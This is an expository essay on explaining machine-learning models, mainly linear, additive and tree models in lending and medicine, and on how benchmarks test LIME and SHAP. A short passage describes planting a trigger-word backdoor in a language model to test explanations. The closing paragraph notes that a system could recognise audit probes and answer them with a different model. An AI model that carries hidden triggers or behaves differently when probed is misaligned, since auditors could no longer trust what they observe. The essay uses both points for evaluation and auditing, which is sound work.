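Another remedy is commonality analysis, which Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) recommend in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* for linear models with correlated features. It separates the variance that only one feature explains from the variance that features explain in common. In the payday example, the balance by itself explains 50% of the variance in repayment, the payday effect by itself explains none, and the two together explain all of it. The common part is therefore 50 + 0 − 100 = −50%, and a negative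 value can be a sign of a suppressor.

Both procedures are post-hoc explanations of linear models that may be very small. They are useful because the researchers can't answer their question from the weights, even though the weights are easy to read.

### Decision paths with unnecessary conditions

A small decision tree can also give a misleading explanation. Suppose a lender accepts any one of ten kinds of security, such as a house, a car or a guarantor. Its tree checks for them one at a time and approves the applicant when it finds one. If it checks for a guarantor last, an applicant with only a guarantor follows a path with ten conditions, which are the absence of the other nine kinds of security and the presence of a guarantor, even though the guarantor alone is enough for approval.

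Only the last condition matters, because the lender approves everyone who has a guarantor. An applicant who took the whole path as the reason for the decision might think that not owning a house helped. Reordering the questions would only shift the problem to another applicant, who would then have the longest path.

A computer can find the unnecessary conditions by dropping each one in turn and checking whether any branch that is still possible leads to a refusal. If none does, the condition stays out. Here, only the guarantor condition remains. Although the tree is small enough for anyone to follow, this shorter explanation comes from a separate step after training.

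Kovalerchuk and colleagues class decision trees as "glass box" models, but doubt that anyone could easily make sense of a branch with 50 conditions. They suggest replacing exact thresholds with words such as "large" and "light", or with a familiar example such as a bucket, which makes the branch easier to understand but less precise.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Whether a suppressor's weight is misleading depends on what the reader wants to know. For the borrower who repays and whose statement comes from just after payday, SHAP can assign 2 points to the recorded balance and −1 to the payday effect. This describes the arithmetic correctly, since a $4,000 balance is weaker evidence of reliability just after payday. But it would be wrong to conclude that borrowers are less reliable after payday.

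Even the claim that the model uses the payday effect is ambiguous. If the lender had taken the same borrower's statement before payday, the balance and the payday effect would both have been $2,000 lower, and the score would have been the same. If a clerk had entered the wrong date but the right balance, the score would have changed by 2 points.

Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They report that SHAP, LIME and many other methods fail this test, and argue that supposedly interpretable models have the same limitation. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* adds that such attribution methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders, which influence both a feature and the outcome. The test suits a doctor who wants to learn about a disease, but it is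 too strict for an auditor who wants to know how a lender's formula treats each entry, because an accurate account of the formula must include its suppressors.

The opposite mistake is to infer how a model works from patterns in its predictions. Rudin accuses the news organisation ProPublica of doing this when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's outputs and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. If so, the linear model could imitate COMPAS's predictions fairly well while using a feature that COMPAS doesn't use.

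Kovalerchuk and colleagues make a related distinction between explainable and explained models. A model is explainable if an expert understands it and how to apply it, and explained only if the expert also accepts it on the basis of knowledge from outside the data. The pneumonia rule about asthma, for example, was explainable from the start, but explaining it took knowledge of how hospitals treat such patients. None of the definitions of a black box covers this second kind of understanding, so an expert can still be puzzled by a model that isn't a black box under any of them.

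### Rudin's case for replacing black boxes

Rudin would avoid the need for most post-hoc explanations by using an interpretable model instead of a black box. She argues that if an explanation matched the black box completely, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. If it matches only 90% of the time, people can't fully trust it. Analysts who find an error must also check both the black box and its explanation.

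This argument shows that a complete and exact copy of a model can be shorter than the original only if the original was needlessly complicated. True statements about part of a model are still possible. For example, the subtotal for travel spending in model B is exact even though it leaves out everything else.

Rudin's other main argument is that black boxes rarely predict better than interpretable models when the data consist of meaningful features. She reports that a simple model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS with its 130 or more factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team far more, because it let them find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data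 arose. Rudin and Carlson write that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate and interpretable model.

The comparisons on real data support a weaker claim. Additive models did at least as well as random forests on the two hospital tasks, but predictions of white-wine quality became clearly worse when researchers limited the interactions between features. Rudin also acknowledges that some applications might require a black box, though she had not encountered such an application in high-stakes work.

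She also has practical objections to complicated models. If people mistype 1% of the answers on COMPAS's forms, more than half of the forms will contain an error. COMPAS also doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and judges who can't see inside it may not know that they have to consider this themselves.

Most of these objections concern size or secrecy. Rudin notes that people can handle only about seven items at once, and she often measures interpretability by sparsity, though she also accepts models that are additive or monotonic. Model B would fail her sparsity test, while C and D would pass easily. Her three-rule replacement for COMPAS is nonlinear, so her argument doesn't support the view that nonlinearity alone makes a model a black box.

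### A defence of post-hoc explanation in medicine

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a black box does, but argues that an approximation can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match the mental process behind their judgments.

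They adopt Søgaard's distinction between training and inference opacity, and attribute inference opacity to a model having more parameters than people can hold in short-term memory. By that standard, model B is a black box even though it is linear, and the doctors they have in mind would need help understanding it. They don't draw this conclusion, and their own examples of black boxes are neural networks, support vector machines and random forests, which are usually both nonlinear and large.

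The best evidence Hatherley and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists used a black box to help them look for lung lesions in chest x-rays. Radiologists who also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, were 4.7 percentage points more accurate. Experts with explanations were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

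They also report less favourable results. In some experiments, explanations made people rely too much on a model or lowered the team's accuracy. In another, uninformative explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations can also be biased or create too much confidence, and that designers can reduce the risk, for example by asking doctors for their own judgment before showing them the model's.

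A more serious limit, noted in one of their footnotes, is that a plausible justification may not be the real reason for a decision. A manager might reject a proposal for lack of money when the real motive is fear of losing influence. Lack of money could be a good justification, but finding the money wouldn't change the decision. Similarly, a lender might give a refused borrower a plausible reason that isn't the model's. A doctor may benefit from an explanation that only helps to check a diagnosis, but a borrower who plans to pay off a debt needs to know that doing so would change the outcome.

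The defence does not address much of Rudin's case, because the x-ray study compared a black box with and without explanations, whereas Rudin proposes replacing the black box with an interpretable model of equal accuracy. Post-hoc explanation is easiest to defend where no such model is available. Images are a plausible case, since Rudin says deep learning has large advantages there. However, she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

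### How bank supervisors define machine learning

Whether a black box is defined by size or by nonlinearity can matter in bank regulation. Many banks in the European Union use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and the estimates help determine how much capital a bank must hold. Regulators call these internal ratings-based (IRB) models. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has considered which of these models raise special problems because they use machine learning.

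The EBA's *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2021) uses "machine learning" to mean models that have many parameters, need a large volume of data and can "reflect non-linear relations between the variables". The EBA kept all three conditions in a follow-up report, *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), and added that the report did not focus on regression models.

A model must meet every condition to fit the description, so B and C don't fit. B has 3,001 parameters but is linear, and C is nonlinear but has only five parameters. E and G fit, and F probably does too. The EBA illustrates growing complexity with trees: a tree of depth two can use at most three variables, while one of depth ten can use 1,023. It also acknowledges that no clear line separates simple models from advanced ones.

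The discussion paper was preliminary and not binding, and the 2023 report contains recommendations. The most recent supervisory text is the June 2026 version of the guide to internal models from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks. The ECB (2026) describes machine-learning models as ones that rely on many parameters, can represent "highly non-linear functions" and/or may need large amounts of data. It adds that they are highly complex and hard to explain.

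The words "and/or" make the description looser, and by itself it might cover B. But a footnote excludes generalised linear models, with linear and logistic regression as examples, so B is exempt however many features it has. The guide's definition doesn't mention additive models. C has only one simple curve, which hardly makes it highly nonlinear, and the lender can also rewrite it as

score = −2 + 0.05 × income − 0.8 × late payments + 0.20 × debt − 0.01 × debt²

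C is an ordinary logistic regression with an extra column for the square of debt, so it appears to be exempt too. Adding columns in the same way would turn a model with millions of products of features into a logistic regression. The EBA noted in 2021 that a linear regression becomes less tractable as it gains higher-order terms.

The ECB expects banks to use explanation tools when a machine-learning model's inputs and outputs have no straightforward relationship. These tools should measure how much each input contributes across all predictions, and how much the main inputs contribute to each prediction. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, were the most common tool among respondents to the EBA's consultation, at 40%.

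A bank that used model B would avoid the expectations specific to machine learning, but it would still have to explain the model. EU law requires every bank with such a model to document its ratings so that third parties can understand and replicate them, and to produce estimates that are "plausible and intuitive". The ECB infers from these general rules that using many inputs requires more justification. A bank could make B's ratings replicable by publishing its 3,001 parameters, but an outsider would need a shorter explanation to understand why one borrower got a particular rating.

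## How the definition changes the way explanations are tested

Someone who receives a short explanation of model B needs to know whether the explanation is correct. Rahnama, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, gives the example of a random forest that classified iris flowers with 99.9% accuracy. LIME and SHAP gave very different explanations of one of its predictions, and the forest's accuracy does not show which to believe. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on models for which they already know the correct explanation, and which models qualify depends on the definition of a black box.

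### Linear models as test cases

Under the nonlinearity definition, a linear model is not a black box, so its weights should show what a correct explanation looks like. *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to build a test with 40 public datasets. The researchers trained linear regressions on the 20 with numerical outcomes, and both logistic regressions and naive Bayes classifiers on the 20 with classes.

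Their known answer, or ground truth, for a feature is its weight times its value. For the applicant to model A who earns $60,000, owes $10,000 and has paid late once, this gives 3.0 points for income, −1.0 for debt and −0.8 for the late payment. For classifiers, they used contributions to the log-odds, which in logistic regression is the score before the S-shaped curve is applied, and had LIME and SHAP explain the log-odds too. In naive Bayes, a feature's contribution is the logarithm of how many times more common its value is in one class than in the other. They assumed that values follow a bell curve within each class. The contribution then generally follows a curve as the value changes, so their naive Bayes models are additive but usually not linear.

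For each case, they ranked the features by the absolute size of their contributions and compared this ranking with the explanation's. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. They also tested local permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with values from other cases and averages the change in the output.

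| Average rank correlation | LIME | SHAP | Local permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

Rahnama and colleagues expected a good method to average above about 0.7. LIME and SHAP did so on all 20 regression datasets but failed on most classification datasets. The averages also hide large differences between cases. On one census dataset, LIME's scores for individual people ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

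Adding numerical features had no consistent effect. When the researchers raised their number from 1 to 45 in artificial datasets, the scores of LIME and SHAP barely changed for linear regression and fell for naive Bayes. For logistic regression, SHAP's scores rose and LIME's fell, although on the real datasets LIME did better with more numerical features. Every method did worse, however, on real classification datasets with more categorical features, such as a person's occupation.

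The gap between linear and logistic regression is puzzling, because a logistic regression is also a weighted sum on the log-odds scale. The ground truth itself is a more likely cause than the two Rahnama and colleagues suggest. They suggest that classifiers have more complex decision boundaries, or that LIME and SHAP are poorly suited to classifiers because they approximate probabilities with a linear regression. But a logistic regression's boundary is a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions), and the methods were explaining log-odds, not probabilities.

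### Three answers for one linear model

For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives each feature a value of weight × (value − average), rather than weight × value. This is because revealing a feature replaces its average with its actual value and changes nothing else in the expected score, whichever features SHAP has already revealed.

Suppose applicants to model A on average earn $55,000, owe $25,000 and have made 0.5 late payments. For the applicant above, the weights, the ground truth of Rahnama and colleagues, and SHAP each rank a different feature first.

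| Answer | Income | Debt | Late payments | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.8 | late payments |
| Weight × value | 3.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 | income |
| Weight × (value − average) | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.4 | debt |

All three rows describe model A correctly. The weights give the effect of one more unit of each feature. Weight times value compares the applicant with someone who has no income, no debt and no late payments, while SHAP compares the applicant with the average. The rank correlation between the last two rows is −0.5, so an exact SHAP explanation would fail the test even though it contains no error.

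Benchmarks use all three answers. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes both the weights and weight times value as natural attributions for a linear model. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses weight times the distance from the average, converted into shares. *OpenXAI* (2022), a widely used benchmark by Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, scores explanations of logistic regressions against a ground truth. According to Rahnama and colleagues, this ground truth consists of the weights.

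| Rank correlation with the OpenXAI ground truth | Home-equity loans | Census incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.876 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.319 |
| Gradient × input | 0.291 | 0.215 |

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. In a logistic regression it equals the weights times a common factor, so the gradient is guaranteed a perfect score. Multiplying the gradient by the input produces the same ranking as weight times value. The ground truth that Rahnama and colleagues use would therefore score only about 0.2 to 0.3 here, so SHAP's low scores are not evidence that it describes these models inaccurately.

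Rahnama and colleagues object that the weights are the same for every case, whereas LIME and SHAP are supposed to explain one case at a time. But multiplying the weight by the feature's value also has a weakness, because the result depends on where the feature's scale has its zero. Measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius would change the result, even if the model were adjusted to give the same predictions. Multiplying the weight by the value's distance from the feature's average would give the same result on both scales.

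### How much of the error comes from the baseline

SHAP's baseline is the average case, while the baseline for weight times value is a case where every feature is zero. Rahnama and colleagues standardised their numerical features by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. This makes the average of each feature zero, so the two baselines are the same.

The ground truth and SHAP's values differed for categorical features, which the researchers split into one column per category, marked 1 if the category applies and 0 if not. Suppose a lender's model gives 2 points to applicants with a guarantor, and 80% of applicants have one. For an applicant without a guarantor, the ground truth is weight times value, 2 × 0 = 0, meaning that the missing guarantor made no difference. SHAP gives 2 × (0 − 0.8) = −1.6 points. If the lender instead recorded the absence of a guarantor as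 1, with a weight of −2 and an intercept 2 points higher, every applicant's score would stay the same. The ground truth would change to −2, but SHAP would still give −1.6.

If the baseline caused the low scores, they should occur mostly in datasets with categorical features. This is the case for logistic regression. On the six datasets without categorical features, LIME averages 0.84 and SHAP averages 0.68, while on the 14 datasets with them, both average about 0.01.

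This pattern doesn't prove that the baseline is responsible, because the datasets also differ in other ways. SHAP scored only 0.22 on a set of spam emails with no categorical features. A different scaling provides a partial check. It sets each feature's smallest value to zero, which separates the two baselines for numerical features as well. With this scaling, the average for logistic regression fell from 0.258 to 0.165 for LIME and from 0.237 to 0.067 for local permutation importance, but rose slightly for SHAP, from 0.212 to 0.239.

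The baseline also cannot explain every error on linear regression. For a linear model, local permutation importance equals weight × (average − value), which is the SHAP value with its sign reversed. Since the test ignores signs, the two methods should get equal scores if they use the same averages. But on an earthquake dataset, SHAP scored 0.845 and local permutation importance scored −0.105. Some of the measured error must therefore come from how the software estimated these quantities or from the cases it used for comparison.

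In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) removed the difference in baselines before scoring by adding the average contributions back to SHAP's values and multiplying LIME's coefficients by the feature values. They also widened the test from linear models to additive models with a few interaction terms, some fitted with smooth curves and some with small neural networks. These models are suitable test cases under the interaction definition.

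With the baseline corrected, SHAP's error on data about house prices, repeat offending and home-equity loans was between 0.000 and 0.003, where 0 means that the explanation's numbers are in exactly the right proportions and 1 that they are unrelated to the true ones. LIME's error was still between 0.06 and 0.19 for the neural networks and between 0.71 and 0.95 for the smooth curves. These models are more complicated than any logistic regression, so SHAP's almost perfect results suggest that much of its apparent failure on logistic regression came from the ground truth, although the two studies used different models and mostly different data.

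### Whether results on linear models carry over

Researchers who test explanations on linear models know that these models are unrealistic. *ShapBPT* (2026) tests explanations of images on an artificial linear model whose output is the share of an object's pixels that are visible, so every pixel of a dog counts equally. A trained network might instead recognise the dog from its head alone, or from the grass around it, so an explanation of that network that highlighted only the head could be correct.

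An explanation method that passes a test on a linear model can still fail on other models. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, each with one known type of behaviour, much as programmers test one function at a time. One network computes a weighted sum. In another, a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a numerical one, as when salary counts differently for old and young applicants. In a third, one feature cancels another. For example, a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. The table gives the mean squared error of three methods, two of which estimate SHAP's values in different ways.

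| Network | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Changing weight | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| Cancellation | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 |

All three methods explained the weighted sum perfectly but made errors when features interacted. The exact size of these errors depends on the ground truth, which Lee and colleagues usually defined by setting features to zero.

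Rahnama and colleagues concede that a method that does well on simple models may not do well on complex ones. But they argue that a method that can't explain a simple model is very unlikely to explain a complex one. This is plausible, but there are exceptions. Integrated gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the case in question. In the cancellation test, its error was 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on a larger network trained on the same task. Lee and colleagues suspect that the trained network spreads the cancellation over several units, so that fewer of the slopes are zero.

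Failing a simple test can still reveal a fault. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, did very badly on a network that computes a weighted sum and converts it to probabilities in a standard way. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to a popular software library that applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. When they corrected this, the error fell from 62.9 to zero.

A fourth study seems to show that LIME and SHAP fail as soon as a model is nonlinear. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues tested them on a model that ranks search results by adding up 100 small neural networks, one per feature. For documents ranked second, with the largest samples, LIME scored 1.94 and SHAP scored 1.96 on a measure of overlap with the true top features. Random numbers scored 1.93, and the best of the study's new LIME variants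 scored 2.46.

But the ground truth here is the raw output of each small network, which has no fixed zero. Adding 5 to the output of one network and subtracting 5 from another would leave every prediction and SHAP value the same, but it could move both features to the top of the ground-truth ranking. The test can't show whether curvature causes the mismatch between SHAP and the ground truth until someone repeats it with centred contributions, as Carmichael and Scheirer's correction would allow.

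Researchers can also plant a known answer in a large model. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. A correct explanation should attribute that response to the trigger word. In a version tuned to respond very reliably, a method that deletes one word at a time scored a perfect 1.00, LIME scored 0.37 and KernelSHAP 0.14. In the version that kept more of its other abilities, no method scored above 0.08. This kind of test doesn't require the whole model to be simple, but it covers only the planted behaviour.

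### What an additive attribution loses when features interact

For model D with independent, evenly split flags, SHAP gives each flag +0.25 when only one is set. When both are set, the output is 0. The flag revealed second lowers the expected output from the average of 0.5 to 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each flag −0.25.

| First flag | Second flag | Output | SHAP, first flag | SHAP, second flag |
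|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| off | on | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| on | on | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| off | off | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The first flag is on in two of these cases and gets opposite signs. Someone who sees only one explanation has no way of knowing this. Compare D with an additive model:

output = 0.5 + 0.5 × flag 1 − 0.5 × flag 2

For an applicant with only the first flag set, the additive model and D both output 1, both have an average output of 0.5, and SHAP assigns +0.25 to each flag in both models. If only the second flag changes, the additive model's output falls to 0.5 and D's falls to 0. If both flags change, the additive model outputs 0 and D still outputs 1. The two models therefore have identical SHAP explanations for this applicant but respond differently to every change in the flags.

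The numbers are correct by SHAP's definition, so a test can't detect the loss by looking for errors. Carmichael and Scheirer's scoring method would give SHAP a perfect score on D. If a model has a term for a pair of features, they compare that term with the sum of the two features' contributions. For D, the contributions of 0.25 and 0.25 plus the average of 0.5 equal the output of 1. They anticipated this problem and also report how closely the groups of features match, a measure that would be 0.5 for D instead of 1.

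Even without such grouping, when they tested the methods on 2,000 artificial formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, every method's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions, and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP did best. LIME failed to produce any explanation for most of the hard formulas, which made it seem to improve on larger ones. It explained 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP.

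When features interact, methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a lender gives 1 point to applicants who meet two conditions and nothing to anyone else. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* works through the equivalent formula, x₁ × x₂, for a case in which both are 1. Integrated gradients gives each condition half a point if the comparison case meets neither condition, but gives the second condition the whole point if the comparison case already meets the first. A ground truth for such a model therefore has to specify the comparison case as well as the model.

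Recent work tries to report interactions separately. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) warns that local approximations such as LIME, gradient-based methods and methods that perturb the inputs can all mask interactions. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) tests whether methods can recover interactions in eight artificial scenarios, such as x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄. Each test runs once on the formula itself, where any error comes from the method, and once on a random forest, boosted trees or a neural network trained on noisy data from the formula, where the error may also come from interactions the model learned by mistake.

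Any test on artificial data should distinguish the formula that generated the data from the model trained on it. Agarwal and colleagues describe data in which the outcome depends on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model could predict well using only C and D. An explanation that correctly named C and D as the features the model used would then fail a test based on the formula.

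### Testing a short explanation of a long model

Under the size definition, model B is itself a black box, so it can't serve as a test case with a known answer. A list of its 3,000 exact SHAP values would be perfectly faithful but almost as long as the model. Carmichael and Scheirer let every method list all the features because they wanted to measure faithfulness, not readability, so their results don't show how well any method can shorten a model.

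Søgaard describes the task as a trade-off familiar from summaries of texts. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* leaves out a great deal, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. The best explanation of a model would minimise

discrepancy from the model + λ × size of the explanation

where λ sets how much accuracy a reader would give up for a shorter explanation. Søgaard notes that researchers can sometimes remove 19 out of every 20 parameters from a neural network with little loss of performance. But a network that started with a million parameters would still have 50,000, so it would remain opaque.

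How well the trade-off works depends on how unequal the contributions are. Suppose all 3,000 of B's contributions to one score have the same sign, and the explanation lists the largest.

| Contributions | Kept by the top 10 | Kept by the top 50 | Features needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.3% | 1.7% | 2,700 |
| Each 0.999 times the one before | 1.0% | 5.1% | 1,932 |
| Each 0.9 times the one before | 65% | 99.5% | 22 |

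In this example, the discrepancy is the percentage of the total left out, and λ is 1 percentage point per feature. If each contribution is 0.9 times the one before, the best explanation lists 22 features, because the 23rd would add less than one point. If all contributions are equal, each feature adds only a thirtieth of a point, so the best explanation lists nothing. With a λ below a thirtieth of a point, it would list all 3,000, but no λ would make a list of intermediate length the best choice.

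Tests designed for nonlinear models can give misleading results here. One OpenXAI measure is the fraction of top features that an explanation shares with the ground truth. If B's contributions are all almost equal, ten features picked at random will include almost none of the true top ten, but they will account for nearly the same share of the total. An explanation can therefore fail this test even though it is about as good as any other of the same length.

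A test should measure the share of the contributions that an explanation keeps and also check whether the listed features lead to the same outcome. When contributions have different signs, the ones left out can reverse the decision. Experiments like those with two and eight weights are needed to test whether people can use a list of 22 features.

### Testing explanations of a hidden model

Under the access definition, an outsider can't check an explanation against the model's parameters. An outsider who can run the model usually removes features and looks at how the output changes. A deletion test replaces the features that the explanation ranks highest, which should change the output a lot if the explanation is good. A preservation test replaces all the other features, which should change the output very little. OpenXAI includes a similar pair of tests.

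Removal tests don't require a ground truth, but the choice of replacement value similarly affects which explanation scores best. For the applicant to model A, replacing one feature at a time with its average changes the score by 0.25 for income, 1.5 for debt and 0.4 for late payments, which matches SHAP's ranking. Replacing each feature with zero changes the score by 3.0, 1.0 and 0.8, which matches the ranking by weight times value. Changing each feature by the same small amount favours the weights. A removal test can therefore score one of the three explanations of a linear model as right and the other two as wrong.

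Removal tests can also disagree with tests based on a ground truth. For logistic regression, Rahnama and colleagues found that LIME came closest to their ground truth on average, but local permutation importance did best on both the deletion and preservation tests.

Interactions between features also cause problems for removal tests. If an applicant to model D has only one flag set, replacing either flag with a random value lowers the expected output from 1 to 0.5. Replacing the other flag as well leaves it at 0.5, so whichever flag is removed last seems not to matter. Removal can also create cases unlike any the model has seen, such as an applicant with an average salary and no employer, and the model's output for them may mean little. Some researchers retrain the model without the removed features, but Rahnama and colleagues point out that the new model may not work in the same way as the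 old one.

When outsiders have only records of past decisions, they can check only whether an explanation predicts the model's outputs. An explanation can predict those outputs accurately and still describe the model incorrectly. Across the datasets and models that Carmichael and Scheirer tested, the rank correlation between a method's accuracy in predicting outputs and its faithfulness ranged from 0.2 to 1.

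Model H counts income twice, using both the figure the applicant reports and the figure the bank has recorded. If the two figures agree for every past applicant, model A's formula correctly predicts all of H's decisions about them. An outsider who accepted A as the explanation would not learn that H rewards people for reporting more than the bank has recorded.

Anyone able to submit the same invented applicant twice, with different incomes, would discover this at once. But LIME, SHAP and removal tests all rely on invented cases, and a lender that recognised such cases could score them with a different model. Carmichael and Scheirer cite several studies in which researchers fooled explanation methods. An auditor with H's parameters, and proof that the lender uses them, would not have to rely on the lender's answers.
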